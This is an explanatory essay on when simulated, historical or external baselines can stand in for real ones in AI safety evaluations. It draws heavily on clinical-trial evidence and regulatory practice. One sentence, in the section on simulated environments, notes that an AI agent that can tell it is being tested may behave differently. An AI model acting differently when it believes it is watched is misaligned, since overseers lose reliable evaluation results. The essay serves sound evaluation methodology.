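# When simulated baselines can stand in for real ones in AI safety evaluations

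## What is a baseline, and what changes when it is simulated?

A baseline is the condition against which a study compares an AI system or a change to one. Safety evaluations need baselines because they measure what a system or safeguard changes, such as how much more a novice can do with a chatbot's help, or how many fewer harmful answers a chatbot gives after an update. The baseline may be people working without AI, the previous model, or ordinary use. Observing it can be slow and expensive, and a rare harm may appear only once in many thousands of conversations. Evaluators therefore increasingly simulate the baseline, take it from an earlier study, or reconstruct it from old records. These stand-in baselines are useful only to the extent that they lead to the same conclusion as the real one.

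*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5, OpenAI's default model, that was meant to improve answers to people in distress. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, it reports 52% fewer undesired answers. The baseline for that figure is GPT-4o, an older model, and clinicians judged 630 answers from deliberately hard conversations. OpenAI also estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic, relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% for the previous GPT-5 to 91% for the new one, so failures fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%.

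All three figures agree in direction, but they differ in the older model, the conversations and the judges, so none can replace another. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard tests do not represent average traffic, and that later measurements may not be comparable with these because its tools keep changing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials of AI with human participants. Its sentence template for claims about an effect has slots for the population and task, the size of the effect, the period and the words "compared with [counterfactual]", which are missing from a claim like "the safeguard halved harmful answers".

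### Comparison groups and how they go wrong

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or systems without the intervention. For example, when someone in distress writes to an updated model, the counterfactual is the conversation they would have had with the old one. An evaluator can send the person's first message to the old model and read the reply, but nobody can know what the person would have written next.

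Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing groups. A provider might randomly send each new conversation to either the old model or the updated one during the same week, and compare the average outcomes. The old model's conversations are a concurrent control, which is a comparison group from the same population observed at the same time. Random assignment makes the two groups exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same average outcome under the same model, apart from chance differences. Users who switch on an optional safe mode and users who leave it off are probably not exchangeable, because cautious people are more likely to switch it on.

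An external control is a comparison group from outside the study. If the provider gave everyone the update and compared October's conversations with August's, the August conversations would be an external control, and a historical one because they date from an earlier period. Medicine has long used external controls, with mixed results. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) separates two designs. In one, every patient in the trial gets the new treatment, and all the controls come from outside the trial. In the other, the hybrid design, researchers keep a randomised control group and add outside patients to it, which is called borrowing. The hybrid is generally less prone to bias, because researchers can compare the borrowed patients with the trial's own controls and see whether they differ.

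Outcomes measured before and after an intervention may differ because of temporal drift, which is change in people, tools, practice or measurement that affects outcomes independently of the intervention. If a provider improved its detector of self-harm conversations in September, its August and October rates would describe different sets of conversations. Confounding arises when something influences both who gets the intervention and the outcome. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives calendar time as a prominent example. Newer models tend to have newer architectures, but also training data closer to the benchmark tasks, so a comparison of old and new models can attribute to the architecture an effect of the data. Selection bias comes from who or what gets into the sample. König and colleagues note that some labs test many variants of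 a model in private and publish only the best score, which gives them an advantage in any comparison of published scores.

Analysts can correct for some of these differences. Zhu and colleagues use "covariate shift" for differences in recorded characteristics and "outcome drift" for the difference in outcomes that remains between otherwise comparable people. If August's users were younger than October's, weighting the August conversations by age corrects for the age difference, but not for any change in how users of the same age write to chatbots. The records alone can't establish that the two groups are exchangeable after weighting. Without an experiment, that judgment depends on prior knowledge of how the data arose.

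### Three kinds of stand-in

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human in a conversation with the system under test. Because it replaces a person, its typical faults are behavioural, such as being more patient or more articulate than real people in a crisis.

A simulated environment replaces an AI agent's surroundings but keeps the real agent. An evaluator testing whether the agent would leak confidential files might build an imitation company network, with invented colleagues and a mail server that doesn't deliver mail. The agent's actions then have no real consequences, which matters a good deal if the agent can tell, because it may behave differently.

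The remaining kind of baseline is a comparison group borrowed or modelled from other data. It relies on real outcomes, used directly or as the basis for a statistical model's predictions, but they come from other people or another time. A misuse study might take its "without AI" success rate from an experiment run two years earlier. Drug companies use "digital twins" for a similar purpose. Koyun (2026) points out in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* that these twins predict how a patient would fare in the control group and leave out the treatment. Social scientists, however, use the term for a language model that imitates a particular person and answers under whatever condition the researcher describes.

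In practice, a baseline can combine recorded and simulated parts. A replay of last month's conversations to a new model uses recorded user messages, but may still have to simulate the web pages and tools that the old model was using.

### One simulated arm or two

How much a faulty stand-in distorts a comparison depends on which part it replaces. Let T be the true outcome with the safeguard and C the true outcome without it, so the true effect is T − C. If 6% of answers are harmful without the safeguard and 4% with it, the effect is −2 percentage points, an improvement of 2 points.

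Evaluators may observe the safeguarded system for real and simulate only the comparison. The simulation yields C + bC, where bC is its error, and the estimate becomes

T − (C + bC) = (T − C) − bC.

Any error in the simulated baseline carries over in full to the measured gain. If the simulated "before" rate is 9% when the true rate is 6%, bC is 3 points and the gain appears to be 5 points instead of 2. The safeguard then seems to have removed more than half of harmful answers, when it actually removed a third.

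Alternatively, both arms run in the same simulation, each with an error of its own:

(T + bT) − (C + bC) = (T − C) + (bT − bC).

When both arms use simulated users, the error in the measured difference is the gap between the two arms' errors. If the true rates are 6% and 4%, and simulated users who are pushier than real ones add 3 points to both, the measured rates are 9% and 7%. The difference is still 2 points, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.29.

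| Case | Before | After | Gain in points | Ratio, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 6% | 4% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only "before" simulated, 3 points too high | 9% | 4% | 5 | 2.25 |
| Both simulated, each 3 points too high | 9% | 7% | 2 | 1.29 |
| Both simulated, each rate doubled | 12% | 8% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both simulated, "before" 1 point too low, "after" 1 point too high | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1 |

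A test set of deliberately hard conversations may behave more like the doubled row, multiplying failures instead of adding a fixed amount, which preserves the ratio but changes the difference. The last row is the most troublesome because its errors are small and average to zero, yet the safeguard's effect disappears. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for two groups of equal size. If a simulation errs by +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in the other, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference is off by δ.

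Running more simulations does not correct a simulator that is wrong about people. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) splits the total error into two parts. One part comes from simulating only a sample of users, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from the simulator's being wrong about people, and it remains however many users are simulated, so a very large simulation gives a precise estimate of the wrong number.

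Zhu and colleagues describe a simple way to show how fragile a one-arm result is. They subtract an assumed bias from the estimate and increase the bias until the confidence interval first includes zero. Suppose the interval around the inflated 5-point gain runs from 3.5 to 6.5. The baseline would have to be 3.5 points too high before the study no longer showed evidence of a gain. The actual error in the example is 3 points, so the study still shows that the safeguard helps, but it greatly overstates the size of the gain.

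With two simulated arms, the comparison is valid only if bT equals bC. Hullman and colleagues set out a condition for this from Perkowski (2025). An error specific to the simulated individual, such as a persona who is always too agreeable, cancels when the same persona goes through both arms. Errors specific to a condition remain, so the simulation must not favour either condition. If the two kinds of error multiply instead of adding, their interaction must also average to zero across the population.

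There is reason to doubt that language models meet this condition. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical test of two health-coaching assistants on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise technically, the other in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model playing the user may portray a serious athlete with the first coach and a fairly inactive man with the second. If the second coach then gets better ratings, the reason may be better coaching or a user who is easier to please. A real participant's fitness is settled before he meets either coach, but the model fills in the simulated man's fitness during the conversation, based on everything it has read so far. The two arms can therefore end up with different people, which confounds the comparison even though the experiment looks perfectly controlled.

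Lin and colleagues also tested for this effect by having simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant instructed to speak well or badly of it. The users then answered questions about things the assistant could not have changed, such as their race or whether they had heard of the title before. For many of the models, the answers differed between the two conditions, though two of the smaller, older ones showed very little difference in the film test. Detailed personas do not solve the problem either. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports on two experiments on default choices using simulated twins of real survey participants, each built with GPT-5.4 from about 127,000 characters of description. Each twin went through both arms of the experiments, so any error peculiar to a person should have cancelled, but the estimated effects were still substantially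 biased.

Which design is safer therefore depends on the two errors. Simulating both arms is better when they differ by less than the absolute value of bC. That seems plausible for a safeguard that barely changes the conversation, such as a slightly stricter filter on final answers. It is much less plausible for one that changes how the assistant talks, because the simulated user then has something new to react to.

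### Ranking, difference and absolute rate

Studies that use the same simulated data can make claims of very different strength. The weakest is a ranking, such as "the new model gives fewer harmful answers than the old one". In the running example, with both arms simulated, the ranking is correct unless the simulation overstates the "after" rate by at least 2 points more than it overstates the "before" rate. A claim about the size of the difference, such as "2 points fewer", is correct only if the errors in the two arms are equal. A claim about an absolute rate, such as "4% of answers are harmful", is correct only if that arm has no error, because there is no second error to cancel it. A company deciding which of two models to release may need only the ranking, but it needs the absolute rate to estimate how many people will receive a harmful answer next month.

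The meaning of a percentage change depends on the underlying rates. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not give the rates. If this is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would reduce unsafe responses by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would reduce them by three quarters.

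The evidence that simulations can at least be trusted for rankings is weaker than it first looks. Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, simulated both arms of 67 past marketing experiments and got the direction right in about 70% of them, but typically overestimated the size of the effect several times over. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 57%, and rerunning the real experiments would have matched the original direction only 69% of the time, so the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulations captured anything specific to each experiment. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management studies in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. However, the models also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human participants had shown none, and a simulator that finds an effect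 nearly everywhere will be right about most of the real ones.

Realistic answers don't guarantee a correct estimate of an intervention's effect either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) measured both properties on the same simulated individuals and found that the statistical pattern among the answers could stay intact while the change due to the intervention was wrong. Koyun found something similar in medicine with a program trained on the results of registered drug trials. It predicted the gap between treatment and comparison groups with about a fifth less squared error than a trivial guess, but a copy that was never given the drug's identity did better still, so the program's accuracy doesn't show that it had learned what the drugs do. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, did make some use of the drug's identity, which cut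 its error by 20%.

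## Why have historical and external controls misled clinical trials?

A trial that compares new patients with past ones has the same weakness as a study with one simulated arm, because an error in the baseline has no matching error in the other arm to cancel it. In medicine, this error has usually made the new treatment look better than it was, because past patients have tended to do worse than an equivalent control group would have done at the time of the trial.

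Doctors had reasons to use historical controls despite the risk. If every new patient gets the new treatment, recruitment takes about half as long, and no doctor has to tell a seriously ill patient that chance will decide their care. In 1974 Edmund Gehan and Emil Freireich argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that investigators could do without a concurrent control group by matching new patients with earlier ones on the features known to affect prognosis. Talbot, Yates and colleagues, in *Need for Randomized Clinical Trials*, disputed that such matching could show precisely enough how the new patients would have fared without the new treatment.

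### Same treatment, different verdicts

In *Randomized Versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (1982), Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith compared other researchers' randomised and historically controlled trials of six treatments, including coronary artery surgery and anticoagulants after a heart attack. The new treatment did better than the control in 44 of 56 historically controlled trials (79%), but in only 10 of 50 randomised ones (20%). Treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of trial. Most of the disagreement came from the control patients, who generally did worse in the historically controlled trials. Adjusting for known prognostic factors, where the data allowed it, barely changed the results.

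Counting favourable verdicts is a crude method. Some of the randomised trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit, and researchers may not have published disappointing historical comparisons. But neither possibility explains very well why the historical control patients did worse than the randomised ones, which suggests that the historical baselines themselves were wrong.

In *Randomised clinical trials*, a 1977 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, the British statistician Stuart Pocock reported 19 cases in which similar patients had received the same treatment in two consecutive trials at the same institution. Their death rates should have been about equal, but they differed by as much as 46% in one direction and 24% in the other. Four of the 19 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. The patients had advanced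 lung cancer and were not detectably different, according to *Comparing patients given treatments today with apparently similar patients given other treatments*, part of Testing Treatments, a public guide to medical evidence. Because the differences went in both directions, no standard correction would have fixed them.

### Drift in care and diagnosis

*Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) gives better supportive care as a typical cause of drift. If nursing and infection control improve, patients live longer on any treatment. Past patients missed those improvements, so comparing patients on a new drug with them overstates the drug's benefit.

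The mix of patients can change too, even within one trial. A Veterans Administration study randomly assigned 2,313 men with prostate cancer to oestrogen or placebo over seven years. Among men who joined in the last two or three years, the two groups survived equally well. But men given placebo in the first few years died sooner than men given oestrogen in the last few, probably because the early recruits were older. If the researchers had used the early placebo patients as a historical control for the later oestrogen patients, they would have concluded that oestrogen prolonged life.

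Better diagnosis can improve the statistics without helping anyone. Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials*, list this effect, called stage migration, among the hazards of historical data. Suppose that doctors classify 100 cancer patients as early-stage, but 20 of them have spread that the scanner can't detect. Of the 80 whose cancer really is local, 80% survive five years; of the 20 with hidden spread, 40% do. Another 100 patients have obvious late-stage disease, and 20% of them survive. A better scanner then moves the 20 hidden cases into the late-stage group:

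| | Early-stage patients | Early-stage survival | Late-stage patients | Late-stage survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 100 | 72% | 100 | 20% |
| New scanner | 80 | 80% | 120 | 23% |

Survival rises in both stages, even though the same 92 of the 200 people survive. A drug introduced along with the scanner would therefore seem to work in both early and late disease, even if it had no effect.

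Drift doesn't always favour the new treatment. Hatswell and colleagues point out that when a new therapy works against early disease, the patients who still progress have more severe forms than past patients did. A useful drug for late disease could then look ineffective compared with its historical controls. The same can happen in infectious disease when a pathogen becomes resistant.

### Selection and confounding

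Patients in trials tend to do better than patients in routine practice, partly because trials exclude the very ill. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in heart-attack survivors that began in the 1960s, planners expected 6% of the control group to die each year, based on a fairly unselected group of survivors. Only about 4% did, and mortality in the treated groups was not significantly different. If the treated groups had been compared with the expected 6% instead, drugs with no detectable effect would have appeared to cut deaths by about a third.

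Copying a trial's entry rules doesn't fully solve this problem. *Methods for external control groups for single arm trials* (Seeger, Davis and colleagues, 2020) mentions selection criteria that no protocol lists, such as easy access to a clinic, support at home and willingness to take part in research. Each can affect the outcome. Selection may also continue after a trial starts, because patients who stay on a drug for a long-term extension have already tolerated it. Their rate of side effects can make the drug look safer than it would be for new users.

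Researchers also choose which past studies to use as controls. If they know the outcomes of several possible control groups, they can choose one in which patients did badly, perhaps without intending to. The simulations in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (2026) show that choosing controls by their outcomes biases the estimated effect and produces more false positives, particularly when researchers have more freedom to choose.

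Confounding is easier to correct for when the differences between the groups are recorded. In one comparison that Seeger and colleagues describe, 28% of the patients who received blinatumomab, a leukaemia drug, were 55 or older, against 10% of the past patients, although both groups had the same minimum age. Older patients are more likely to die, so this imbalance would have made the drug look worse than it was. Analysts can correct for it with a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics belongs to the trial rather than the outside data. Weighting or matching patients by this score balances many characteristics at once.

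Propensity scores can't balance patient characteristics that nobody recorded. For example, the same investigators ran two trials of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, in patients with heart failure, using the same protocol. Placebo patients in the second trial had a significantly lower death rate than comparable placebo patients in the first, and adjusting for the recorded characteristics did not explain the gap.

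Randomisation protects against both kinds of confounding only if doctors can't predict which treatment each patient will get. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) examined 145 papers on treatments for heart attacks. At least one prognostic factor was significantly unbalanced between the groups in 14.0% of the studies that concealed the random assignment from doctors, 26.7% of those where doctors may have been able to see it, and 58.1% of those without randomisation. Some imbalance is expected by chance, since a study that checks three independent factors at the 5% level has about a 14% probability of finding at least one unbalanced. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the much higher figure in non-randomised studies.

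### Outcomes and clocks

Identical patients can appear to have different outcomes if researchers measure those outcomes differently. In 1968, a revision of the international classification of diseases assigned almost 15% more deaths to ischaemic heart disease than the previous version. The next revision, in 1979, reduced the number by a similar amount. If a trial had compared cardiac deaths in 1969 with those in 1967, the first revision could have made a harmless drug look dangerous. A comparison across 1979 could have made a drug with no effect appear to prevent cardiac deaths.

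Measurement errors can bias a comparison for or against the new drug. Trial staff examine patients on a schedule and ask about side effects, while insurance records contain only the problems for which someone submitted a bill. Records that miss events make the outside group look healthier and the new drug more harmful. But a doctor who knows that a patient is taking a promising drug may judge an ambiguous scan generously, which makes the drug look better. Deaths from all causes are less prone to these errors, because recording a death requires little judgment and no decision about its cause.

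Survival rates also depend on when researchers start following patients. Suppose a new treatment has no effect, and out of every 100 patients, 20 die within six months of diagnosis and 40 are alive after three years. A historical group followed from diagnosis has a three-year survival rate of 40%. If doctors give the new treatment only to patients who survive the first six months, 80 people qualify, and the same 40 survivors make up 50% of the treated group. The treatment appears to raise survival by ten percentage points. Epidemiologists call those six months immortal time, because nobody who died during them could have entered the treated group.

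Hatswell and colleagues describe a common source of this bias. Some trials require patients to wait after stopping their previous treatment before joining (a "wash-out" period), so the results include only people who survived the wait. This favours whichever group had to wait, usually the trial patients if the controls come from ordinary medical records. Earlier diagnosis has a related effect. If doctors find a cancer two years sooner but the patient dies on the same day they otherwise would have, survival measured from diagnosis is two years longer.

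As with simulations, these errors don't shrink as the study grows. Suppose that 60% of today's patients survive with or without the new treatment, but only 55% of past patients did. With 100 patients in each group, the apparent gain of 5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 19, so the researchers would remain unsure whether the treatment helps. With 10,000 in each group, the interval runs from about 3.6 to 6.4, which would look like strong evidence that the treatment improves survival even though it doesn't.

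### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

Chemotherapy damages bone marrow, which limits the dose a patient can survive. In the 1980s, oncologists began treating breast cancer with doses above that limit, removing some of the patient's marrow before treatment and returning it afterwards. They hoped the higher doses would kill cancer cells that ordinary doses left behind.

Peters, Ross and colleagues (1993), in *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow support as consolidation*, gave high-dose chemotherapy after standard chemotherapy to women whose cancer had spread to ten or more lymph nodes, which meant a poor prognosis. Of the 102 women who registered, 85 were eligible. After two and a half years, an estimated 72% were alive without a relapse, compared with 38% to 52% of similar women in three other trials of conventional chemotherapy, a gap of at least 20 points that seemed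 too large to ignore.

High-dose therapy spread well before randomised trials could report results. *Stage III and oestrogen receptor negativity are associated with poor prognosis* cites a survey that counted 5,886 breast cancer patients who received it in North America between 1989 and 1995. Over those years, the share who died within 100 days fell from 22% to 5%, as doctors switched from bone marrow to stem cells taken from the blood and supportive care improved. The treatment was also changing, so a study from 1989 was a poor guide even to transplants in 1995.

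In 1999 researchers presented preliminary results from five randomised trials in metastatic or high-risk breast cancer. CancerNetwork reported that four showed no survival advantage. The following year an audit discredited the fifth, a South African trial.

William Peters, who had led the 1993 study, also led the largest of the trials in high-risk patients. It randomly assigned 785 women to the high-dose treatment or to an intermediate dose of the same drugs. According to the final report, *Prospective randomized comparison of high dose chemotherapy* (2005), 61% of the high-dose group and 58% of the intermediate-dose group were free of relapse and other events after five years, a difference that chance could easily explain. Overall survival was 71% in both groups. The treatment killed 33 women in the high-dose group and none in the intermediate-dose group.

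According to Peters's account of the early results in CancerNetwork, the high-dose patients had done as the pilot data predicted, but those on the intermediate dose had "done much better than expected". The earlier study had therefore been fairly accurate about the new treatment but had badly underestimated how well patients would do on the alternative, the same pattern that Sacks, Chalmers and Smith had found. Selection probably explains a good part of the underestimate, since a woman had to be fairly fit to be offered a transplant.

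The intermediate dose was itself stronger than standard treatment, so it may have helped those patients. Peters argued in 2001 that women in the trial had done better than women in studies of standard-dose therapy alone (*High- vs Intermediate-Dose Chemotherapy in Stage II/IIIa Breast Cancer*, Oncology News International, 2001). But this comparison also relied on patients from outside the trial, so it had the same weakness as the first. The intermediate dose also cannot explain the results elsewhere. *What can we learn from phase II adjuvant trials in melanoma?*, which uses the breast cancer case as a warning, says the benefit was not reproduced because patients on conventional treatment survived much longer in the randomised trials than the historical controls had.

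### How large is the bias?

*Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (Moroz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) estimated the typical size of the error from using historical controls in childhood cancer trials. Planners of a randomised trial predict how the control group will do to decide how many patients to recruit. Moroz and colleagues reasoned that a historically controlled study would have used much the same figure as its baseline, so they compared the predictions with the actual outcomes in 47 control groups.

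The control patients did better than predicted in 34 trials, worse in 12 and exactly as predicted in one. On average they did 3.8 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 7.0). That error is larger than the new treatments' average advantage over the real control groups, which was 3.2 points. If the treatments had been compared with the predictions instead, their average advantage would have been 7.0 points, and the median relative benefit would have risen from 9% to 22%.

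A planner's prediction is only a proxy for a historical control group. Some planners may have rounded the figure or guessed cautiously, and a careful historical study would match patients individually. The estimate also comes from one branch of medicine. Still, it agrees in direction with the older evidence, and the gap was almost uncorrelated with the trial's number of patients or year of publication.

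Individual results ranged from 23 points worse than predicted to 34 points better, and in 18 of the 47 trials the prediction was wrong by at least 10 points. Subtracting 3.8 points from every historical comparison wouldn't solve the problem, because a researcher with only one comparison can't tell how large its error is or in which direction.

### Historical comparisons that were right

Some treatments work so well that these errors hardly matter. Doctors needed no randomised trial to see that penicillin worked against pneumococcal pneumonia, or that early drugs worked against malignant hypertension, a rapidly fatal form of high blood pressure. More recently, six of nine infants treated with sebelipase alfa for a rare enzyme deficiency were alive at 12 months, while all 21 infants in the historical group had died by then. That difference of 67 percentage points is about twice the largest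 gap that Moroz and colleagues found, which was 34 points.

In these cases doctors knew what would happen without treatment, the outcome was hard to misjudge, and the effect was far larger than any plausible bias. Ghadessi and colleagues reviewed drug approvals and found that most of those that had relied on historical controls involved a large effect, a life-threatening disease with no other treatment, or both. Pocock's criteria for acceptable historical controls and drug regulators' rules are meant to identify suitable cases in advance. A new treatment that raises survival from 55% to 60% may be well worth having, but errors in a historical comparison can easily hide an effect that small.

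The blinatumomab study is a more interesting success because it depended on careful adjustment. Researchers had data on 1,112 past patients with the same kind of leukaemia. They compared these patients with those given blinatumomab, first within risk groups and later using propensity scores, and got similar answers. About a year after the first results appeared, a randomised trial produced estimates close to theirs. Seeger and colleagues take this as evidence that the historical comparison would have supported a sound conclusion by itself. It would have, but researchers couldn't have known that beforehand from the agreement between the two methods, because both used the same records and would have missed the same unrecorded differences between patients.

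## When do regulators accept a control group from outside the trial?

Drug regulators have to decide whether to trust an external control without waiting for a randomised trial to confirm it. Much of their thinking follows a list of criteria that Stuart Pocock published in 1976.

### Pocock's criteria

Pocock had hybrid trials in mind, in which past patients supplement a randomised control group. He set six conditions for using the past patients:

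| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| They received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as the new control group | Comparing a new drug with an outdated version of standard care |
| They took part in a recent study with the same entry rules | Drift in care and diagnosis, and differences in who qualifies |
| Researchers judged their outcomes by the same methods | Changes in measurement that look like changes in health |
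| Their important characteristics, such as age and severity of disease, were similar | Confounding by recorded differences |
| The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators | Unwritten differences in how doctors select and treat patients |
| Nothing else suggests that their results should differ | Problems that the other conditions miss |

These conditions reduce the risk of error but don't remove it. The repeated treatments in Pocock's own letter met most of them, but some of their death rates still differed widely. Trials with no randomised controls also lack the built-in check that hybrid trials have.

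Outside data rarely meet all six conditions. Hatswell and colleagues therefore replace the pass-or-fail list with questions about how two studies differ and whether statistical methods can correct for the differences. They apply these questions to cetuximab, a bowel cancer drug. The trial that supported its licence gave the drug to all 329 patients, with or without a second drug, so it couldn't show how patients fared on standard care. Other researchers later found 66 patients who had received standard care at the trial's three largest centres. These patients were treated at a different time from those in the trial, and the researchers published no patient characteristics. They had also recorded only survival, which ruled out a comparison of tumour response, the trial's main outcome.

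Ghadessi and colleagues suggest avoiding such mismatches by first finding a good historical control group and then designing the new trial to resemble the old study as closely as possible.

### What regulators ask for

The main international guideline is ICH E10, on the choice of control groups, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2001. The FDA's most detailed advice is in *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), which the agency's website still listed as a non-binding draft in March 2026.

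The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is further behind. Its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (May 2026) described specific European guidance as "currently lacking". The agency planned to discuss a draft in late 2026 and adopt the reflection paper by mid-2027. EMA's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) covers trials in which everyone gets the new treatment. The agencies ask for much the same things, though their documents differ in status.

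Above all, regulators want the disease to have a predictable course. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so a cancer trial can measure a drug's effect without a control group by counting the tumours that shrink. The FDA considers external controls unsuitable if doctors don't understand a disease's course well or if it varies a lot between patients. The EMA has a stricter concept, "isolation of treatment effect", for outcomes that no patient could have had without an effective treatment. It concedes that few trials fully meet this standard. The outcome that best isolates the effect may not be the one that matters most, since a drug that shrinks tumours doesn't necessarily prolong life.

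The outcome should also be objective, since nobody in an externally controlled trial is blind to the treatment. Routine records capture strokes and heart attacks fairly reliably, but often omit the scheduled scans and standard measurements that trials rely on. Where possible, the FDA wants assessors who don't know which treatment a patient received to judge the outcomes again in both groups.

Even then, the effect has to be large. ICH E10 calls for much bigger differences and much stronger statistical significance than a randomised trial would need. It suggests that the new treatment should clearly beat the best-performing control group if there are several possible ones. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, a separate FDA guidance on rare diseases typically reserves external controls for effects that are "large and self evident" or diseases with a well-understood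 course.

Companies must give the FDA data on each individual patient in both groups, because reviewers can't check the matching or reassess doubtful outcomes from group averages alone. The agency also wants companies to choose the control group and the analysis before the trial starts, without seeing the outside patients' outcomes. They should list every data source they considered and explain why they rejected some. These steps make it harder to pick a control group just because it favors the treatment. At an EMA workshop on external controls (EMA, 2025), speakers pointed out that researchers can't always plan every detail before they know what the records contain. Some suggested setting the rules for making choices in advance, rather than the choices themselves.

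Finally, there must be a good reason not to randomise. In a draft, the British regulator, MHRA (2025), mentions cases where randomising would be unethical, infeasible or very slow. It also prefers hybrid trials to those with only external controls. The FDA recommends another design if an external control is unlikely to give a credible answer, however rare the disease. ICH E10 adds that randomised trials, too, can detect dramatic effects quickly if an independent committee monitors the results.

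### An approval and a rejection

In November 2025 the FDA approved Kygevvi for thymidine kinase 2 deficiency, an inherited disease that weakens muscles and can stop patients from breathing. The medical literature describes only about 120 patients. The FDA compared 78 treated patients with 78 untreated patients identified from published reports and medical records. Three of the treated patients died (4%), compared with 28 of the untreated patients (36%). Over ten years, average survival was 9.6 years with the drug and 5.7 years without it.

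According to the FDA's summary of the trials, the untreated patients were matched by age at first symptoms. The groups could still have differed in other ways, such as how long patients had already survived before treatment began. But even if such differences explained half of the deaths in the untreated group, the comparison would still be 14 deaths against 3, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Death is also an outcome that is hard to misjudge.

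In the same week, the FDA rejected troriluzole, a drug for spinocerebellar ataxia, an inherited disease in which patients gradually lose coordination. Its maker, Biohaven, had compared patients taking the drug with untreated patients from two long-running studies in the US and Europe. According to Senate testimony by the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann (2026), the drug slowed the disease by 50–70% over three years. *FDA CRL*, Global Key Solutions' summary of the rejection letter, lists the FDA's objections, which include limited comparability between the groups and insufficient matching on important confounders.

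A poorly matched control group could produce an apparent slowing as large as 50–70%. If the untreated patients were going to decline twice as fast as the trial patients anyway, a useless drug would seem to slow the disease by 50%. Doctors also assess ataxia partly by watching how patients walk and speak, which leaves more room for judgment than counting deaths. According to FDA meeting minutes that Biohaven quoted in a statement carried by the investor site TipRanks, only a "large and robust treatment effect" could overcome the biases of such a design.

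The two sides also disagree about whether the analysis was planned in advance. Biohaven said the FDA had cited a lack of advance specification, but Schmahmann testified that the company had submitted its protocol and analysis plan for review and had specified nine outcomes beforehand.

The FDA's approach isn't always predictable. According to an April 2026 BioSpace report, the agency agreed in 2024 to let uniQure, a biotechnology company, rely mainly on an external control for its Huntington's disease gene therapy. In late 2025 it asked instead for a trial in which the control patients would have sham surgery. Yet a February 2026 draft on treatments for extremely rare diseases allows comparisons with untreated patients, although the law firm AGG notes in *New Frontier* that the standard for approval remains the same.

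### How wrong would the baseline have to be?

In tipping-point analysis, which Zhu and colleagues describe, researchers increase an assumed bias until the confidence interval includes zero. This helps show whether an effect is large enough to remain even if the baseline is bad.

Suppose that 60% of 400 treated patients recover, compared with 20% of 400 past patients. The gain is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34 to 46. The interval would reach zero only if the 20% baseline were about 34 points too low, so that 54% of the treated patients would have recovered without treatment. If only 30% of the treated patients recover, the gain is 10 points, with an interval from about 4 to 16, and a true baseline of 24% is enough to remove the evidence of a benefit.

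| | 60% against 20% | 30% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain, with 95% interval | 40 points (34 to 46) | 10 points (4 to 16) |
| True baseline at which the evidence of benefit disappears | 54% | 24% |
| True baseline at which the estimated benefit is zero | 60% | 30% |
| True baseline at which the evidence points to harm | 66% | 36% |

These figures assume that the width of the interval stays the same as the baseline changes, which is close enough for a rough check.

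The tipping point means little until researchers compare it with the errors they could plausibly have made. Moroz and colleagues found an average error of 3.8 points in childhood cancer trials, which would almost eliminate the evidence in the 30% example. The 60% result would hold up under every error they found except the largest, 34 points. Recruiting more patients would move the first tipping point in the 30% example from 24% towards 30%, but never past it.

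Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing the range of errors to test before seeing the results. They also describe the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an effect. If R is the ratio of the two success rates, the E-value is

R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For 60% against 20%, R is 3 and the E-value is about 5.4. To explain the whole effect, an unrecorded trait would have to be, for example, at least 5.4 times as common among treated patients and make recovery at least 5.4 times as likely. For 30% against 20%, R is 1.5 and the E-value is about 2.4, and a trait of that strength is much easier to imagine.

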